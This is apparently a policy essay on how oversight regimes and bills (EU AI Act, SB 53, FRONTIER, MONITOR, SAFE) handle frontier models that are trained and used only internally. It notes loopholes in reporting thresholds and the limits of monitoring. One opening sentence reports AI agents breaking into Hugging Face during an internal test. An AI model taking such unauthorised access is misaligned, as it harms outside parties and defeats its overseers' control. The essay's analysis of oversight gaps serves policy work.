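A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas, never release it, and spend a year using thousands of copies to write code and design better models. The public would have no benchmark scores, downloads or web traffic to examine, but the model could still affect outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the breach led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

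Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is computing. A hundred thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If their developer had publicly described only one training run of 10^26 operations in that period, about two-thirds of the computation would be unexplained. That would not be suspicious, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments and also need chips to serve customers. Physical monitoring can put an upper limit on the size of a secret training run, but it cannot show that one took place.

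Under Whittlestone and Clark's original design, officials would miss this model completely, because they would look only at what a customer could buy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's request for notice of large training runs would reveal that the model existed, if the company replied. Mulani and Whittlestone's reports would reveal more, including early test results. But the last two of these reports are tied to release, so officials might hear nothing about the finished model during its year of internal use.

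The EU AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A developer planning a European release might have to notify the Commission while the model was still in training, but a developer that intended to keep its model in Texas would have a good argument that it had no duties under the Act. The revoked American order would have handled that second case better, because its reporting duty began before training and did not depend on release, though it gave officials no power to stop the model's use.

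California's SB 53 already requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state depends on the developers' own assessments, though, and cannot learn from a summary what a developer failed to test.

The July version of FRONTIER would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and it would have let the commerce secretary suspend that use for up to 90 days at a time. But a developer counted as "large" only if it had more than $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending on AI. The "very large" developers, which had to hire an auditor, needed more than $5 billion in revenue. An independent company that had raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would have been in neither category,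 even though that kind of company would be the most likely to have a strong model and no public product. Defining the categories by spending alone would close this gap.

MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release, so a company that never releases its model would not need approval. SAFE handles this case best because government evaluators would also test models before internal use. Legislators would still have to define when internal use begins, since researchers can put a model to work before they finish training it. The evaluators would also need records of what the company's chips were running, or they might test only the models the company chose to mention. Protection for whistleblowers, another of the Ada Lovelace Institute's options, would give evaluators a second way to learn about models the company hadn't mentioned.

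SAFE's emergency powers would let the commerce secretary order a company to halt a dangerous internal model almost as soon as the bill became law, but it could be another year and a half before government evaluators start the tests that might find one.
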